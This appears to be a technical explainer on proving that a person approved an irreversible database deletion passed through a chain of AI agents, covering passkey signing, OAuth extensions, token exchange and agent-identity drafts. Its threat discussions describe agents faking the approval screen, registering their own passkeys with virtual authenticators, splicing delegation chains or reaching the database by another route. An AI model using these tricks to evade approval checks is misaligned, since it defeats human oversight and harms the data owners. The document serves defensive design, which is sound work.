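A digital signature can give the hosting company evidence of Dana's approval that doesn't depend on the contractor's word. Dana's device holds a private key, which it uses to sign data. The hosting company holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. If the contractor changes one character of the signed data, the check fails.

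The signed data also has to contain the right facts. For the deletion of `orders_2019`, the hosting company needs to know:

- who approved it, as a named person and not just an account at the shop;
- exactly what that person approved;
- when they approved it, and how long the approval is valid;
- under what authority, meaning whether the shop lets this person decide about this table;
- which agents the request passed through.

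The list of agents matters least here. If Dana signs the exact call, no agent between her and the database can change it, so the list mainly helps trace a mistake afterwards. The list would matter more if she signed something as loose as "clean up old data", because each agent could interpret it differently.

### Signing one deletion

Suppose the hosting company runs an approval page at `db.example.com`, and its delete function rejects any call without a valid signature from the right approver. Dana first registers a passkey there, which is a key pair that her phone, laptop or security key creates for that one website. She unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. *Web Authentication* (2026), the passkey specification from the web standards body W3C, also called WebAuthn, allows only pages from that site to use the key.

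When the database agent calls the delete function, the hosting company's software creates a record of the request:

```json
{
  "action": "delete_rows",
  "approver": "dana@shop.example",
  "database": "shop-prod",
  "expires": "2026-11-12T18:10:00Z",
  "nonce": "k3Zt9QmX1vB7sLw0YpRe4A",
  "rows": 41200,
  "table": "orders_2019"
}
```

The model chose the table, and the software fills in everything else by counting the rows, looking up the approver for that table and adding a single-use nonce.

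The software then needs a standard form for the record. JSON allows extra spaces and any order of fields, so two programs can write the same record differently and get different hashes. In Python, the software could sort the fields, remove the spaces and compute the hash like this:

```python
def canonical(record):
    text = json.dumps(record, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
    return text.encode()

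challenge = hashlib.sha256(canonical(record)).digest()
```

Different programming languages can write the same number in different ways, so if programs in several languages compute the hash, they should follow published rules such as the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. According to AGNTCY, A2A allows signatures over a standard form of each Agent Card.

The approval page shows Dana the same record in plain words: "Delete all 41,200 rows of `orders_2019` from the shop's live database. This cannot be undone." Ordinary code writes this text, so no model can soften it. She should open the page on her phone or another device that agents don't control. An agent with access to her browser could change the table's name on the screen to `test_orders`, while her signature would still approve deleting the rows of `orders_2019`.

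The contractor can pass her the page's address. If the contractor substituted a page on another domain, her browser wouldn't let that page use the passkey, so the page couldn't collect a signature.

When Dana chooses to delete, the page gives the hash to her browser as the challenge. In an ordinary login, the challenge is a random value that prevents anyone from reusing an old response. Here it also identifies the deletion. The browser puts the challenge and the site's address into a short text. Her device signs a hash of that text together with its own data, which includes flags for whether someone touched the device and whether it verified the user.

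Before deleting anything, the database's software checks the response:

```python
def delete_with_approval(call, approval):
    with db.transaction():
        lock_table(call.table)
        pending = lock_pending(approval.nonce)
        record = {
            "action": "delete_rows",
            "approver": pending.approver,
            "database": call.database,
            "expires": pending.expires,
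            "nonce": pending.nonce,
            "rows": count_rows(call.table),
            "table": call.table,
        }
        verify_passkey(
            approval,
            public_key=registered_key(pending.approver),
            challenge=hashlib.sha256(canonical(record)).digest(),
            origin="https://db.example.com",
            require_user_verification=True,
        )
        if pending.used or expired(pending.expires):
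            raise ApprovalRefused()
        mark_used(pending.nonce)
        run_delete(call.table)
```

`verify_passkey` stands for a WebAuthn library function that raises an error if any check fails. The software rebuilds the record from the call it is about to run, so Dana's signature for `orders_2019` fails if the call names another table. It also fails if the row count has changed since she saw it, and the software then has to ask her again.

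Each part of the scheme prevents a particular failure:

| What the developers leave out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A standard form for the record | The database rejects Dana's genuine approval because two programs computed different hashes |
| The hash in the challenge | Her signature shows that she was on the page, but a program can attach it to another table |
| A readable text made from the record | She signs something she can't read and has to trust an agent's description of it |
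| A device that agents don't control | The screen shows `test_orders` while she signs for `orders_2019` |
| A private key for Dana alone | Any program that shares the key can produce her approval |
| User verification | Anyone who picks up her security key can approve by touching it |
| Checking the signature | The contractor can make up an approval |
| Rebuilding the record from the call | The signature is valid, but the database deletes another table |
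| The expiry time | Someone uses her November approval in March |
| Marking the nonce as used | The shop restores the rows from a backup, and a repeated request deletes them again |
| Enforcing the check at the database | An agent with another route to the database deletes the rows without approval |

User verification is easy to leave out because WebAuthn's default setting, "preferred", allows a response without it. The hosting company has to change the setting to "required".

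Since Dana is using the hosting company's own page, the company could skip the signature and just store her click after she signs in. But then someone who stole her login session could approve the deletion, and the only evidence would be a log that the company could have written itself.

### Who is behind the passkey

The signature proves that someone used the key registered under Dana's name. W3C notes that user verification indicates that the same user took part each time, but doesn't identify a particular person. Several people can count as one user if they share a device's PIN or have all enrolled their fingerprints on it.

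The link between the passkey and Dana therefore depends on how the passkey was registered. In one of W3C's workplace examples, an employer mails the employee a security key that already contains a passkey and sends a temporary PIN separately. Some passkeys also sync between devices, so Dana's may be on an old tablet at home. The signed data shows whether a passkey can sync, so the hosting company could refuse such passkeys for deletions.

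An agent could also produce valid approvals with no person present if it managed to register a passkey of its own in Dana's account. For testing websites, WebAuthn defines virtual authenticators, which are programs that imitate a security key. By default they respond to every request as if the user had consented, and a setting makes user verification succeed too. To guard against this, the hosting company can ask for attestation at registration, which is evidence of the kind of device that created the key. It should also let only the shop's administrators add approvers.

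The shop should also keep its own copy of its approvers' public keys. Otherwise the hosting company could register its own key under Dana's name, and the company's signed records would prove little to the shop in a dispute.

### What the OAuth standards can prove

A shop that deals with dozens of companies may not want to register its approvers' passkeys with each of them. The hosting company can instead rely on the shop's identity provider. This usually works through OAuth 2.0, a family of standards in which an authorization server, often run by the identity provider, gets a user's consent and issues an access token to a program. The service that holds the data checks the token. In Dana's case, the shop's authorization server confirms her approval by issuing the token, so the hosting company has to trust that server's login checks and records.

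#### Describing the action

OAuth originally limited tokens by scope, a short label such as `tables.delete`. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, added a field for requests that a label can't express, such as transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. The field, `authorization_details`, could describe Dana's deletion like this:

```json
[{
  "type": "https://db.example.com/table-change",
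  "locations": ["https://db.example.com/shop-prod"],
  "actions": ["delete_rows"],
  "datatypes": ["table:orders_2019"]
}]
```

The authorization server uses these details to ask Dana for consent, and ties the token to what she granted. It must reject unknown types and fields, so an agent can't add a field that the consent page can't display.

A token permits every combination of the values listed in one object. If the object listed two actions, `export_rows` and `delete_rows`, and two tables, `test_orders` and `orders_2019`, the token would permit both actions on both tables. If Dana meant to delete the test table's rows and only export the real table's, the request should use two separate objects.

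Lodderstedt and colleagues define no standard way to compare two requests, because the meaning of each field depends on the service. The hosting company therefore has to write its own rule for whether an earlier approval covers a new call. The details in a token also don't limit it to one use. The token in the standard's example lasts an hour, so to prevent reuse the database would have to record which tokens it has already accepted for a deletion.

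The two companies also have to agree on the types in advance. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for programs to look up descriptions of the types, and a standard error for requests with insufficient details. The database could use such an error to report exactly which permission is missing, and the agents above it could pass that up to Dana.

#### Requiring a fresh login

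The database may also require Dana to have logged in recently or by a particular method. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) lets a service reject a token that doesn't meet such requirements. The database could answer the delete call with the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and `max_age=300`, which requires a login within the last five minutes. The client then sends Dana to the authorization server and returns with a new token that contains the time and method of her login. Renewing the token later doesn't change the login time, so an agent can't make an old login look recent that way.

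Logging in doesn't approve an action. If Dana logged in at 2:00 to read a sales report and her token's scope included deletions, an agent could use the token at 2:04 to delete a table. The database should therefore require both a recent login and details that name the table.

In a chain, the maintenance agent receives the error, but Dana isn't there to log in, so the agent has to pass the demand up like any other request for her. Bertocci and Campbell also warn that a malicious service could abuse the mechanism to trigger prompts.

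#### Recording the chain

Each service should receive a token made for it, so a program often has to exchange the token it received for another before calling the next service. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards, defines the exchange. The new token can list the programs involved:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
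  "aud": "https://db.example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "database-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "maintenance-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
    }
  }
}
```

The `sub` claim identifies Dana as the person the work is for, and the outer `act` claim identifies the program now acting for her. Each inner `act` identifies an earlier program, so the orchestrator is innermost. Another claim, `may_act`, can identify who is allowed to act for her.

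Dana's name in `sub` shows only that the agents are acting for her, not that she approved the deletion. If a program exchanges her token without presenting one of its own, the new token can leave out the agents entirely, so the call looks as if Dana made it herself. The IETF also tells services to base access decisions only on the current program and the token's main claims, and to treat earlier programs as "informational only". The database therefore couldn't refuse a request on the grounds that the nested entries show the contractor handled it.

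*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up sent to the IETF's OAuth mailing list, warns that nothing protects the individual steps in the list, so an attacker could combine steps from two genuine tokens into a chain that never happened. The authorization server normally signs each token as a whole, so the attacker would presumably have to get a server to accept the mismatched parts during an exchange.

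Several Internet-Drafts try to improve how tokens record the chain of actors. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six variants, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether they only declare it or also verify it. An earlier version on the IETF site (IETF, 2026) gives MCP and A2A systems as examples. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one way to represent the programs acting for a user across several kinds of token. It includes a way to classify those programs, which might let a service tell an agent from other software. Internet-Drafts are works in progress, and anyone can submit one.

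#### Proving authority

A verifiable credential is a statement that an issuer signs about a person, organization or program. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check it without contacting the issuer. The shop could issue Dana a credential stating that she may approve deletions of operations data. The hosting company would then know that order records are outside her authority, as long as it trusts the shop to issue such credentials and can check whether the shop has withdrawn hers.

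AGNTCY uses the same format for the badges that identify an agent's publisher, but they contain no approval from Dana.

| Part | Who approved | Exact action | Time | Authority | Agents in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey signature over the record | The holder of Dana's registered key | Yes | The record's expiry | No | Only if the record lists them |
| Rich authorization details | The token names the user | Yes | The token's expiry | No | No |
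| Step-up authentication | How the user logged in | No | When the user logged in | No | No |
| Token exchange | The user the agents act for | No | The token's expiry | Who may act for the user | Listed, but not protected step by step |
| Verifiable credential | The person or agent it describes | Only if the issuer includes it | Its validity period | Yes, if the verifier trusts the issuer | No |

The simplest combination of existing standards is for the hosting company to ask for rich authorization details and a recent login. The shop's authorization server could reach Dana on her phone through the backchannel approval described earlier, which also accepts `authorization_details`. This is probably the better choice for routine work with a trusted customer. For an irreversible deletion, Dana's own signature on the record is stronger proof, because the hosting company doesn't have to rely on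 another company's log.

### Proposals for agents

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, reports that OAuth assumes a user is present to give consent and that one program then calls one service. Using OAuth unchanged in a chain of agents pushes developers to let agents reuse the user's own token or to give them broad, permanent keys. The review found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain trace a request back to the person who started it, and no widely deployed token format with a verifiable chain.

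*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) extends OAuth and its login layer, OpenID Connect, so that a user can delegate authority to an agent through tokens. It also suggests that users set a policy in one place for all their agents. Dana could use such a policy to forbid deleting order tables, but because it would be a standing rule, she would still need another mechanism to approve this particular deletion.

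*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) addresses the wider problem for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. It describes available resources and open problems but doesn't define a token that a database could check. A separate proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025), adds standard fields for an agent's identity and its chain of delegation, with rules for validating the chain. The write-up on chain splicing lists this proposal among the affected specifications.

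*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving each agent an identifier that doesn't depend on a single central issuer, and using verifiable credentials for statements about the agent. A shared layer would manage sessions and enforce policies across systems. That could help a shop cut off a compromised agent everywhere, but every company in the chain would have to join the same architecture.

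The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025 with a specification and sample code, uses signed approvals for purchases. In the first version, a shopper who is present signs a cart mandate for specific items at a set price. A shopper who will be away signs an intent mandate, which limits what an agent may buy later. Both are verifiable credentials, so a merchant can check a mandate even after several agents have passed it along. A cart mandate resembles Dana's signed deletion, but an intent mandate is closer to a standing approval, since someone still has to judge whether a purchase fits the shopper's limits.

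#### AGNTCY's approval for one task

AGNTCY's task-based access control is partly in use. An administrator lists the tools an agent may call, by their real names, and can mark some as needing approval. The system checks the rules at each call, so a change can take effect on the next call, before a token expires. The approval notification shows the calling agent, the agent or server it is calling, and the tool. Dana would see `delete_rows` but apparently not `orders_2019`, so she couldn't tell the real table from a test one.

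The design for single-task approvals would fix this, but AGNTCY doesn't issue them yet. The sample approval names the user and the chain of agents, gives the task's identifier, and permits only restarting one service. It also contains a key's fingerprint, so a thief who copied the approval couldn't use it without the matching private key. In Dana's scheme, a copied approval is less dangerous even without a key fingerprint, because it permits only the deletion she approved and works only once.

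The approver would also see the original goal, but only the specific action can limit what the agents do. A service cannot check a call against a goal written in ordinary prose, such as "clean up old data".

| Proposal | Does it cover more than one hop? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* | It covers delegation from a user to agents | Research proposal |
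| South and colleagues | It is a discussion paper, not a protocol | Published, nothing to deploy |
| Nagabhushanaradhya | Yes | One author's proposal |
| *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* | It is meant for systems of several agents | Proposed architecture |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Yes, because the signed mandate can pass between agents | Specification and sample code at launch |
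| AGNTCY's approval rule | No, each approval covers one call | In use |
| AGNTCY's approval for one task | Yes | Design only |
| Prasad and colleagues | Yes | Draft of June 2026 |
| McGuinness | Yes | Draft of April 2026 |

Developers who need verifiable approvals in a chain today therefore have to combine the older standards themselves. Dana's signed record avoids much of the difficulty because the database checks her signature directly and doesn't need a trustworthy history of the agents. The scheme is harder to use when she has to approve something before anyone knows the exact call. Most proposals for longer chains are meant for that case.

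### What a signature can't prove

Even if every check passes, Dana may not have understood what she signed. W3C defines consent to include "reading and understanding prompts", but the signed data records only a touch or a successful fingerprint check, neither of which shows that she read anything. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and a signature would have made those approvals look more deliberate than they were. The approval page can help by asking Dana to type the table's name and by listing unresolved doubts, such as whether the table contains refunds. If the signed record includes that list, anyone can later check whether the page warned her about the refunds.

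A signature also can't prove that Dana was free to refuse. Her manager may have told her to approve everything the contractor requests, or the page may make refusing much harder than approving. The shop can record refusals along with approvals, make both buttons equally prominent, and let Dana refer a request to somebody else. An approver who has never refused any of hundreds of requests deserves a closer look, although the requests may all have been reasonable.

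Dana's key also doesn't prove that she had the authority to decide. The shop needs to give the hosting company a current list of who may approve deletions for each table. The hosting company should check the list when the deletion runs, because Dana might change jobs after signing. If `orders_2019` belongs to the head of finance, the record should name that person as the approver. For the most important tables, the shop could require both Dana and the table's owner to sign.

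Finally, the description may be wrong even though the hash matches. `orders_2019` might contain orders from 2020 because of a faulty import, or somebody might rename the tables after Dana signs. The row count would reveal a swapped table only if the numbers differed. The description would be more reliable if the record also included the table's internal identifier and the dates of its oldest and newest orders. If the software gets these facts directly from the database, a mistake by one of the agents can't change them.

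The usual defense against a manipulated screen is a trusted display, meaning that the device holding the key shows the action itself, so software on another computer can't change the text. Passkeys don't provide this, even on a phone with its own screen. The prompt in W3C's example shows the account and the site that is asking, but not the deletion. The W3C made WebAuthn's third version a finished standard in August 2026. The identity blog self-issued reports a proposed extension for signing arbitrary data with a key related to a passkey. The hash would then not have to go into a login challenge, but the device still might not be able to display the data.

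The hosting company can also keep the exact text of the approval page and include its hash in the signed record. If Dana later said that the page had named a test table, the company could produce the text and check it against the hash she signed. The saved text would show what the page was supposed to display, but a malicious browser extension could have changed the words on her screen, so she should still approve deletions on a device that agents can't reach.
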